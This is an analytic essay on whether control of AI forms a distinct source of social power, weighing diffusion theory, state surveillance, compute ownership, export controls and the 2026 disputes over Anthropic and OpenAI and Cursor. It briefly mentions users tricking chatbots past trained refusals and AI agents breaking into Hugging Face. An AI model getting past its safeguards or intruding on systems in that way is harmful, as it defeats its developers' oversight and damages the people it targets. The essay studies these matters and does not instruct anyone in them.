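If a technology's effects depend on its users, then countries with many good users should gain more than countries with the best inventors. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, argues this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks a country's rise depends on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies through its economy. Many scholars had thought it depended on dominating the newest industries and collecting their profits.

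In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this partly to machine tools, which spread through many American industries because colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but companies in its other industries were slow to adopt computers, and it never overtook the United States.

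For AI, this means that a country with thousands of firms able to apply a good model could gain more than one whose laboratory trains the best model. But Ding's theory is about the rise and fall of countries over decades, not what a leading AI company could do to its own government in the meantime.

People disagree even about how fast AI has spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual statistics exaggerate its spread because they measure access rather than how much people use AI or what for. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis,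 up from 11 percent the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI adoption feels faster than they think it is. People who went online in the 1990s had often waited years for computers to get cheaper, and had tried the internet at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, and they usually decide not to.

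The numbers for ChatGPT and for doctors are about two years old, and use may have grown a good deal since. More importantly, how fast a technology spreads doesn't show whether it is a source of power. Literacy took centuries to spread and smartphones about a decade, and neither became one. Slow adoption matters because it means AI's controllers still depend on large numbers of managers and employees to turn its capability into anything useful.

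### Are large models more like books or markets?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think large models should be compared with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, not with electricity. These all help people use information that other people have gathered. A price, for example, sums up a vast amount about supply and demand, so a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. Such summaries always leave something out. Before 2008, central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the financial crisis was building.

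A large model does something similar for text and pictures. It condenses what millions of people have written and lets others rearrange it. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues conclude that people mistake large models for intelligent agents because they like to put characters into their stories.

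Comparing AI to writing supports the view that it is only a technique, but comparing it to markets and bureaucracies may not. In Mann's theory, markets and bureaucracies are organizational means through which economic and political power work. If a large model does for written culture what a market does for the economy, it begins to resemble the organizational means of a separate source of power.

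The resemblance to a market is limited because a market constrains the people in it. A wheat farmer has to sell at the going price, but job applicants who use the same chatbot don't have to adjust to one another. They might have to if employers came to expect the kind of letter it writes, though even then nobody would be giving them orders. But a developer can change a model, whereas nobody sets the price in a competitive market. Farrell and colleagues also notice this, and warn that centralized ownership of large models could let the owners take most of the benefits. They would rely on remedies like those people organized to win against earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

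### Delegating power to a device

The philosopher Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, gives the technique view an account the others lack of how a technology enters into relations between people. On his account, a technology helps someone exercise power by giving them a new ability or by making an old one cheaper, easier or more reliable. Brey lists five ways to control what others do: coercion, seduction by reward, force, manipulation and leadership, which covers both authority and persuasion.

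Someone can use technology to control others on the spot, as when a police officer uses a baton, or from a distance, as when a guard locks a door remotely. They can also set up a device in advance and leave it to work without them. Brey calls this delegated power, and his examples include speed bumps and the heavy key fobs that make hotel guests hand in their keys. A developer exercises delegated power in the same way through a model that refuses certain requests or steers shoppers towards a product.

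On Brey's account, then, AI can give people new powers without adding a new *kind* of power. To use one of his examples, a country that builds a nuclear weapon can make a threat that it couldn't make before, but it is still practicing coercion. For Brey, exercising power also requires that the person in control intend the result. By this standard, OpenAI exercised no power over Hugging Face in July, because none of OpenAI's managers intended the attack.

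Brey distinguishes dependence from power. When a water company replaces a village well with pipes, the villagers come to depend on it, but the company gains power over them only if it has the will and the means to exploit their dependence. OpenAI showed the will when it moved to end Cursor's access to its models, but its means were limited because Cursor can build on other developers' models.

People subject to a technology can also resist it. Drivers buy radar detectors, and some users trick chatbots into answering questions that the developer trained them to refuse. Brey, who adapts the idea from the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger, calls this counterdelegation.

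### Steam engines do not pursue tasks

The best reply begins with the fact that AI, unlike every other technique on the list, can take an assignment and work out how to complete it. A steam engine or an alphabet can't do that. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the related point that when machines replaced muscles, people moved on to work with their brains, but it isn't clear what they would move on to if machines replaced brains as well.

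This reply is strongest against Farrell and colleagues, because they wrote in March 2025 that large models were not agents. They allowed that future systems might be, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face sixteen months later had to work out for themselves how to get in. The reply is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument concerns the organizations around a system. But an agent that carries out a whole task also does some of the learning that its user would otherwise have to do, which could shorten the third stage they describe.

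Defenders of the technique view can answer that people have always delegated tasks to others who decide how to carry them out. A tax collector works out how to find a hidden barn, yet nobody thinks tax collectors are a fifth source of power. The taxpayer faces political power whether a person or a program finds the barn. This answer works for classifying power by how it reaches people, but it doesn't address the collector's ability to refuse, which is what the case for a fifth source is about. An AI agent that obeyed reliably would combine a human deputy's range of abilities with a speed bump's inability to refuse. Brey's theory covers both human deputies and devices such as speed bumps, but it does not consider how much stronger a ruler would be with a delegate that had both advantages.

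### Users and controllers

The other half of the reply is that slow diffusion describes the people who use AI, not those who control frontier systems. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies. Something new can also have gradual effects at first.

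Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how a controller can speed up diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. Then OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a switch that selected the model automatically by default. Use rose dramatically, though users hadn't learned anything new or reorganized their work.

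A controller can also reach people who haven't adopted AI at all. Hugging Face didn't need to install OpenAI's agents for them to break in, and a program can persuade a voter who doesn't know how to use one. Adoption figures don't measure the controller's power in these cases. People who see AI as only a technique can still call the first case crime or warfare and the second propaganda, and they can point out that defenders and rival campaigns may use AI too. They have no similar explanation for a controller who stays well ahead of everyone else.

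Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that nobody can infer AI's effects from its capability alone, but thinks that AI is becoming infrastructure as well as a tool. It counts as infrastructure when others build their routines around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. Whoever controls it can then set the terms on which others act without giving orders. Herrera takes this idea of structural power from the political economist Susan Strange. But electricity grids also meet his conditions, and governments have long treated the companies that run them as businesses that need regulating.

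Control of a technique has been concentrated before without becoming a separate source of social power. In much of early medieval Europe, most people who could write were clergy, so kings had to staff their writing offices with them. This gave churchmen influence at court, but literacy strengthened a network they had already organized through ritual and doctrine. Their advantage shrank as merchants and lawyers learned to write.

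The technique view depends on AI spreading as literacy did. A merchant who learned to write could eventually do it as well as a monk, and the monk could not use his own literacy to stay ahead. But a developer that keeps its best model private, and uses it to help build the next one, might stay ahead however many people use the older versions. So far, no company has the near-monopoly that the clergy once had, because several developers compete at the frontier and published models follow some distance behind.

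## Does AI mainly extend the reach of the state?

On one version of the technique view, AI extends the reach of modern states, just as written orders let medieval kings govern places they couldn't visit. It adds only to infrastructural power, a state's capacity to carry out decisions throughout its territory. AI helps governments identify, tax and police people more thoroughly, but they are still using the political power they already had.

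### Where the state's power comes from

Mann's 1984 essay lists four kinds of logistical technique that have helped states reach into society. The first is a centrally coordinated division of labor. An army that keeps its infantry, cavalry and artillery distinct, for example, usually beats one that mixes them up. The second is literacy, which lets officials send the same message across the whole territory and record legal duties. The third is coinage and standard weights and measures, which let people trade under the state's guarantee of value. The fourth is faster movement of messages, people and goods by better roads, ships and telegraphs. AI fits easily on this list, since a government that can read a million tax returns overnight gains the same sort of advantage that earlier governments gained from the telegraph.

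Mann argues that none of these techniques belongs to the state, and literacy is his main example. In Mesopotamia, scribes at temple storehouses used picture signs to record who owned what and who owed what to the community. Writing stayed inside the bureaucracy for many centuries and supported the first despotic empires. Alphabets and parchment became common around 1000 BC. Traders, village priests and small trading peoples such as the Phoenicians then took the lead in using writing, and came to rival the empires. Techniques also move from private groups to the state. Mann thinks the Soviet Union's systems of surveillance and accounting resembled ones that capitalist firms had pioneered in the West.

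If states have no techniques of their own, their independence must come from something else. Mann's explanation begins with the need for enforceable rules, because custom doesn't cover new situations, people can't bargain over everything, and force alone wears out. States also do several jobs at once, such as keeping order, fighting wars, maintaining roads and redistributing goods, so rulers can play off the groups that want these things against each other, though Mann notes that this tactic isn't unique to states. Only a state has authority that extends from a center and stops at a border. Landowners, merchants and generals need someone to exercise this authority, and they couldn't do it themselves without changing how they are organized.

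Mann argues that even the state doesn't owe its power to a technique, so being a powerful technique wouldn't by itself make AI a new source of power. For the same reason, showing that anyone could copy AI wouldn't rule out a fifth source. For control of AI to be one, the people who control it would need a form of organization as distinctive as the state's territorial center, and developers don't obviously have one. Like General Motors in Mann's example, they control a function and sell it wherever they find demand.

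### What governments use AI for

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, lists criminal justice, tax auditing, social services, immigration and defense among the areas of government that now rely on machine learning and related technologies. He includes simple statistical programs as well as neural networks because they raise many of the same political questions.

AI has probably made the most difference to identifying people. Lazar notes that manual surveillance takes a lot of labor and money, whereas face recognition lets a government use a large camera network to track almost everyone. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract between an AI firm and a city police department in China's Heilongjiang province for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

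Tax offices use AI to find what people haven't declared. In a French trial that officials reported in 2022, software searched aerial photographs of nine departments for swimming pools, which raise a property's tax bill. It found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax. Inspectors could have found the same pools by visiting every street, but that might have cost more than the tax.

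Welfare offices use AI to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch tax authority used a program, trained on past cases, to flag suspicious claims for childcare benefit. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The program influenced which parents came under suspicion, but they had to pay because the tax authority had the legal power to collect the money.

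Drafting rules is the newest of these uses. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws, and officials expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. A draft has no legal force until the country's rulers adopt it. But a program can act as a rule without anyone adopting it. Lazar borrows the term "technological management" for the practice of making unwanted behavior impossible instead of punishing it. For example, if an online benefits form has no box for unusual circumstances, nobody can claim an exception, even if the law allows one. The form's designer, who may work for a contractor, has then made a rule.

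### Facial recognition and protest in China

Policing is the state function with the best measurements. Beraja and colleagues studied whether facial recognition helps local governments in China control unrest, using data through 2020. They collected 9,267 protests, political demands and threats from a database of news reports. They also matched almost three million government contracts to a list of 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies.

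Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district that usually consists of a city and its surroundings) was one standard deviation higher, or about 18 more incidents, security agencies signed 0.2 standard deviations more AI contracts in the next quarter. That is about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Something else, such as economic growth, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest that they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. This raised the estimate from 0.2 to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

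Finding out whether the technology worked was harder, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference either, so the results probably aren't explained by well-run cities having both more technology and less unrest.

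The figure describes only the extra unrest that comes with certain weather, so it doesn't mean that facial recognition reduced protests by a quarter. The estimate is also imprecise, and only marginally significant in the simplest version of the model. Beraja and colleagues say their results don't show that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

Newer evidence points in the same direction. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses data on 136,330 protests and image-recognition software that located cameras in 8.2 million street photographs. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, they reduced protests within 200 meters and may have pushed some of them a block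 or two away. The paper's explanation is that people avoid cameras they can see, whereas facial recognition lets the police identify organizers before a protest grows. But the paper reports an association, and police forces that buy facial recognition may also be doing other things to stop protests.

Neither study covers the latest generation of AI. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports to warn the police as soon as an incident begins. Other Chinese institutions have proposed adding satellite images, social media posts and reports from social services. The patent and proposals show what the designers want, but not whether such systems work or the police use them.

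### How to measure a state's reach

Whether AI has increased infrastructural power depends on what one measures. Political scientist Hillel Soifer's *State Infrastructural Power* (2008) finds three meanings in Mann's definition: the central state's capabilities, its reach across its territory, and its effects on society. The Chinese contracts measure capabilities and the protest figures measure effects, but neither shows whether the state's control over remote villages has increased.

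In later work on Latin America, Soifer divides the concept into security, extraction and administration. The evidence on AI is good only for security. The French swimming pool case is an example of extraction, but €10 million is a tiny amount for a national treasury. In the Dutch case, the state reached further into people's lives but administered its own law badly.

Other researchers measure a state's reach by counting its local officials. Broadstreet's blog post *State capacity* cites Francisco Garfias, who counted the bureaucrats in each Mexican municipality after the revolution. AI could make such counts misleading. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Someone counting officers would conclude that these departments had become weaker. Lindvall and Teorell (2017), in *State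 Capacity as Power*, avoid this problem by defining capacity as how strongly a state's policies bring about the results it wants, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program collects a tax.

### What happens to citizens' leverage?

A government that hires fewer officers also needs the cooperation of fewer people. This matters because infrastructural power has usually worked in both directions. Schroeder explains that in the modern state it reaches "not just downward but upward", so organized groups can use it to influence the government. Mann thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some of this power in exchange for despotic control. Neither mobilized its population for the Second World War as fully as Britain, whose citizens had more say.

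AI could let a government have both despotic and infrastructural power. *State Power and Staying Power* (Slater and Fenner, 2011) includes coercing rivals, collecting revenue and registering citizens among the mechanisms that keep authoritarian regimes in power, and software can help with each of them. AI could also remove a weakness that Mann sees in earlier despotic states. Their agents kept "disappearing" into society with the state's land, booty and skills, which private groups then used to build power of their own. Mann asked whether the Soviet Union had ended this cycle, because it controlled its provincial officials better than any earlier state, but he left the question open. Seven years later, the Soviet Union collapsed, and managers and officials took over much of its property. A program that assesses taxes can't take state property for itself, although the people who run it still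 can.

Defenders of the state reading can accept all of this. On Mann's account, people hand a task to the state because doing so is useful, and rulers become despotic when people can no longer control how the state carries it out. AI could make that loss of control more likely, but the result would be a more despotic state, not a new source of power. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson warns that AI law enforcement could push democracies toward authoritarianism in this way. So far there is little evidence that officials or citizens have lost leverage because of AI. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying AI, but they still needed officers to analyze its output.

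### When the supplier can refuse

A bigger problem for the view that AI mainly extends the reach of the state is that governments rent much of their AI from private companies. This matters least in China. Beraja and colleagues found that two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. This resembles Mann's account of writing, since other users took up a technique that the state had paid for. But the firms are hardly independent of the state, since, as Beraja and colleagues point out, even China's most successful entrepreneurs have little protection from the Communist Party.

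Governments elsewhere also depend on companies to carry out their policies. In *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*, Stokols and Kollar (2025) use the cases of Thailand and Taiwan to argue that a state's infrastructural power depends on key domestic firms. Many governments have no domestic firm that makes frontier models, so they have to rent these models from foreign companies.

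Technology companies sometimes deny services to a state. In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. According to *The Guardian*, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

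A larger dispute followed in the United States, where the Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. By February 2026, the department wanted permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split.

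Anthropic had tried to limit what the Defense Department could do with a model it was already using. Arms manufacturers don't usually tell their customers whom they may shoot, and a rifle couldn't enforce such a rule. A model can. Lazar observes that developers who train models to refuse certain requests are partly using the models to govern users. If the user is a ministry, the developer is setting rules for officials. Like a feudal lord whose vassals owned their horses, the Defense Department depended on something it didn't own. But it could turn to other developers and punish Anthropic, so the refusal hurt both sides but wasn't a veto. It might have been one if no other company had had a good enough model.

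### How the state reading does on the five tests

The state reading implies that control of AI should fail all five tests of a separate source. It is right about form, at least for the ways governments use AI now. The Dutch parents paid because officials and courts could make them, and Chinese protesters stayed at home because the police could arrest them. AI helped the authorities find these people but didn't create a new way of making them comply. Tax offices and police forces were also already trying to achieve most of these effects. Facial recognition is easy for a government to obtain, since Chinese city police bought it through ordinary contracts.

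The view that AI mainly extends the reach of the state is weaker at explaining why AI was developed. Police contracts encouraged the development of facial recognition in China, but private investors paid for most of the development of frontier models, with consumers and businesses in mind. The view also doesn't explain who holds the power, because the people who decided what Claude would refuse to do for the Defense Department were not government officials. People who think AI is only a technique therefore can't attribute the developers' power to the state, and have to show that it is the ordinary power of owners.

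## Is owning compute different from owning other capital?

If AI developers have only the ordinary power of owners, the things they own should behave like other property. Compute is the easiest of these to compare with a factory. A company buys the machines, rents them out or makes something with them, and hopes to earn back more than it paid before they go out of date. A shipping company does the same with its ships, and Mann would say both have economic power.

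The amounts are unusual, though. According to Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*, which uses Bloomberg's figures, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $150 billion on capital projects in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. Twenty-one other American companies, including the largest carmakers, railroads and defense contractors as well as ExxonMobil and Walmart, expected to spend a combined $180 billion. The essay compares the boom to nineteenth-century railroad building. But railroad track lasts for decades, while the big cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, so an owner who stops buying soon falls behind.

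In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. OpenAI uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, that had reached 618 megawatts by then, with six of its eight buildings finished, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*. Several companies share control of the Abilene site. Crusoe developed it with outside finance, Oracle rents the buildings and supplies the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle. Such arrangements support Herrera's view that power over AI lies partly in control of finance and supply chains, not only in owning models or data.

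Very few companies supply the chips. Nvidia sells 80 to 90 percent of the processors, TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This gives all three a great deal of economic power. But Standard Oil had a similar hold on American refining, and a court broke it up under competition law in 1911.

Compute may still differ from ordinary capital in two ways. It may replace workers, whereas earlier machines mostly helped them, and its owner can measure how much people use and cut them off.

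### Would compute replace workers?

Oracle's representatives say the Abilene campus will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but Kern cites a Texas Tribune figure of about 100 people needed to run it. Power stations also employ few people for what they cost. A data center could differ from them in its effect on jobs elsewhere, because the AI it runs may do work that clerks, programmers or lawyers do now.

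Economists measure how easily machines replace workers with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 2 percent more machinery per worker. The standard formula, called the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, is:

Output = [0.4 × K^r + 0.6 × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is capital and L is labor, each measured relative to its starting amount, and σ is the elasticity. The 0.4 is capital's weight. If markets pay workers and owners what they add to output, labor starts with 60 percent of income. When capital per worker is k times its starting level, labor's share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × k^r).

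The same increase in capital can lower or raise labor's share, depending on how easily machines replace people. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5. If capital per worker rises tenfold, k^r is the square root of 10, or about 3.16, and labor's share falls to 0.6 / 1.86, or about 32 percent. A hundredfold rise lowers the share to 13 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so k^r is 0.1 after a tenfold rise, and labor's share goes up to about 94 percent.

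The formula also gives the wage, and the output that would remain if everyone stopped working. The table includes an elasticity of 1.25 because one well-known study found that value.

| Elasticity | Capital per worker | Output | Wage | Labor's share | Output left if everyone stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 60% | 16% |
| 2 | 10× | 3.5× | 1.9× | 32% | 46% |
| 2 | 100× | 21× | 4.6× | 13% | 76% |
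| 1.25 | 10× | 2.9× | 2.3× | 49% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10× | 1.6× | 2.4× | 94% | None |

Wages rise in every case, even where labor's share falls sharply, so workers could become richer and lose power at the same time. The last column is the most relevant to the case for a fifth source, because it measures how much output workers could threaten to withhold. With an elasticity of 2 and a hundred times the capital, owners would lose only about a quarter of output in a general strike. With an elasticity of 1.25 and ten times the capital, labor's share falls below half, but a strike would still stop almost all production.

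Most estimates of the elasticity are well below 2. *Measuring capital-labor substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after correcting for weaker methods and for journals' preference for striking results. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) estimated about 1.25 by comparing countries where machines had become cheaper at different speeds. Gechert and colleagues think such comparisons are one reason estimates are too high.

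All of these estimates come from machines that couldn't draft a contract or fix a program, so they may have little bearing on AI. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the relation between compute and researchers directly, using data from four AI developers. One of their methods suggested that compute replaces researchers. The other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that more of one requires more of the other.

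Even if the elasticity is high, capital per worker has to grow enormously before labor loses most of its leverage. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals a little over 2 percent of American annual output, while the capital in the formula includes every road, house and factory. But the same amount of computing gets cheaper as chip prices fall, so effective capital can grow faster than spending on it. If that continued until a strike no longer hurt anyone, owners would still hold economic power, but unions and the need to keep staff would no longer restrain them.

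### Measuring compute and cutting it off

The other reason for doubt is that compute is easy to control, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Training a large model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical, so an owner can keep people away from them, which is much harder with data, algorithms or a trained model. People can also count computing power, report it and check the reports. Finally, a few companies control key steps in making the chips.

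Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do it, and enforce rules. They also warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

Cloud companies such as Oracle keep their machines and can cut off a customer at any time, which gives them a power over customers that most sellers lack. A steelmaker can refuse to sell a beam, but it can't take one back out of a customer's bridge. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use this power by having cloud companies check who their customers are, keep records of large projects and cut off customers who break the rules. They think a cloud company could recognize many kinds of work from the pattern of computing without reading the customer's data.

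The cloud company still can't decide how a customer's model behaves, and it doesn't necessarily know what the customer is training it to do. It knows how many chips the customer uses, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing and capability is uncertain and keeps changing, because developers learn to get more from the same chips. An owner of compute is therefore a gatekeeper, and a government can control it through the same properties that let it control its customers.

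### Cloud capital or ordinary capitalism?

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that the largest technology companies own a new kind of capital, which he calls cloud capital. It consists of networked machines and software that learn what people want and steer what they do, whereas a steam engine helps its owner make things to sell. Amazon, for example, uses its website to control which sellers a shopper sees and charges the sellers for reaching her. Varoufakis calls this charge a rent, not a profit. In his account, the sellers are like vassals, and ordinary users, whose unpaid clicks improve the software, are like serfs. He concludes that capitalism has already given way to another system.

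The technology critic Evgeny Morozov attacked earlier versions of this idea in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He argues that companies such as Google invest heavily, employ researchers and compete to sell products, as capitalists do. He also thinks capitalism has always relied on monopoly and state help as well as wages and markets, so finding monopoly and state help in Silicon Valley doesn't prove that capitalism has ended.

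The spending figures support Morozov's view. Companies that could live on rent alone would have little reason to increase their investment nearly fivefold in four years, and competition between them explains the increase better. The essay in Janata Weekly, which is at least as critical of the companies as Varoufakis is, also describes the boom as capitalism, led by a few giant firms with the backing of finance and government. Varoufakis could answer that his new lords invest to enlarge their domains. His argument would then depend on whether the vassals can leave, which differs greatly between a seller on Amazon and a company that rents chips by the hour.

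By Varoufakis's own definition, most rented compute is ordinary capital, because a rented chip doesn't shape what anyone wants. The steering he describes comes from software, data and a large audience. The dispute also matters less for Mann's theory than it seems, since medieval landlords who lived on rent had economic power too. If Varoufakis is right, economic power has changed form and perhaps merged with some ideological power, but that doesn't add a fifth source.

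### Export controls reach chips already sold

Three conflicts in 2026 set owners of compute or models against a government or each other. Property, state power or something else could have decided the outcome of each.

Chinese companies could often rent abroad the advanced AI chips that American export controls kept them from buying. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article in the National Law Review, describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips as data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs the controls, had advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on such rules.

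Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required data centers anywhere in the world to have an American license to use controlled chips to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. By the agency's measure, that amount equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them this way.

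State power clearly overrides property rights here. An operator in Malaysia has to ask Washington before accepting certain customers, even if it has paid for its chips in full. But Mann defines political power as stopping at the border, so American law alone doesn't explain why the operator would obey. Companies that already provide such services must get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This threat works because chips go out of date quickly and the operator will want the next generation. The American government is therefore using the chip industry's economic power to govern people outside its territory.

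Nvidia can use that power without a government rule. According to Tom's Hardware, it told data-center operators earlier in November that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. It isn't clear how well operators complied, or how much Nvidia was acting on its own judgment rather than to satisfy the government.

The industry also influenced how strict the controls were. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses for these chips across most of the world. Four months later, after companies and allied governments protested, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the agency would refuse to license certain chips for China. Sellers had to meet conditions, including shipping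 no more than half as many chips to China as they sold for use in the United States.

The November rule formally removed most of the Biden rule, including a category created to control exports of model weights. So the American government gave up a claim to control models while claiming more control over the machines, which Sastry and colleagues had said were easier to withhold. The new claim may not be secure, because WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress has not passed the bill.

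### Texas stops new connections

By August 2026, data center developers had asked the Texas grid for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, although state officials expected that many of these projects would never be built. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers that wanted to join the grid, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The same day, ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped approving connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more.

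In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. Some construction permits went through anyway. After environmental groups noticed, the agency suspended them and closed its automated filing system so staff would have to review paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

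The companies had money and land but couldn't use either to make ERCOT connect them. Voters had a large part in this. Residents of both parties had campaigned against data centers all year over their demand for power and water. On 3 November, Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Citizens used the state to restrain the companies, which is the infrastructural power that Schroeder describes as reaching upward.

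Ten days after Abbott lost, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, and permits resumed by 16 November. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center. But a permit to build is of limited use without electricity, and The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended.

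Wealth helped companies get around the pause. Kern finds that the projects going ahead are those with a customer and their own power supply, such as a plant Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. A company that can pay for a private power station depends less on the state's grid, though it still needs an air permit from the state.

State power decided most of the outcome, and owners of other heavy industry would probably have had the same trouble. The limit on new connections was based on megawatts and also covered cryptocurrency mines, so it applied regardless of whether a building would train a frontier model. An aluminum smelter can use hundreds of megawatts too, and a governor who feared for the grid could have paused new smelters as well.

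### OpenAI and Cursor

Two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, OpenAI decided to end Cursor's access to its models. The decision involved no regulator. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had broken them through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

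Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic promised to supply more computing for its own models in Cursor. Customers who wanted OpenAI's models could also have bought access directly from OpenAI and used it in Cursor. OpenAI's refusal would have inconvenienced some programmers but not seriously threatened Cursor.

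OpenAI let the 12 November deadline pass without cutting anyone off, and on 2 December it announced an agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX persuaded OpenAI with these protections or with money.

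Owning compute did not decide the outcome in this case. SpaceX had one of the largest data centers in the world, but that didn't entitle it to OpenAI's models. OpenAI, which rents much of its computing, could still bargain because it controlled the models. So if AI developers have a power that owners of other capital lack, it more likely comes from controlling models than from owning the machines that run them.

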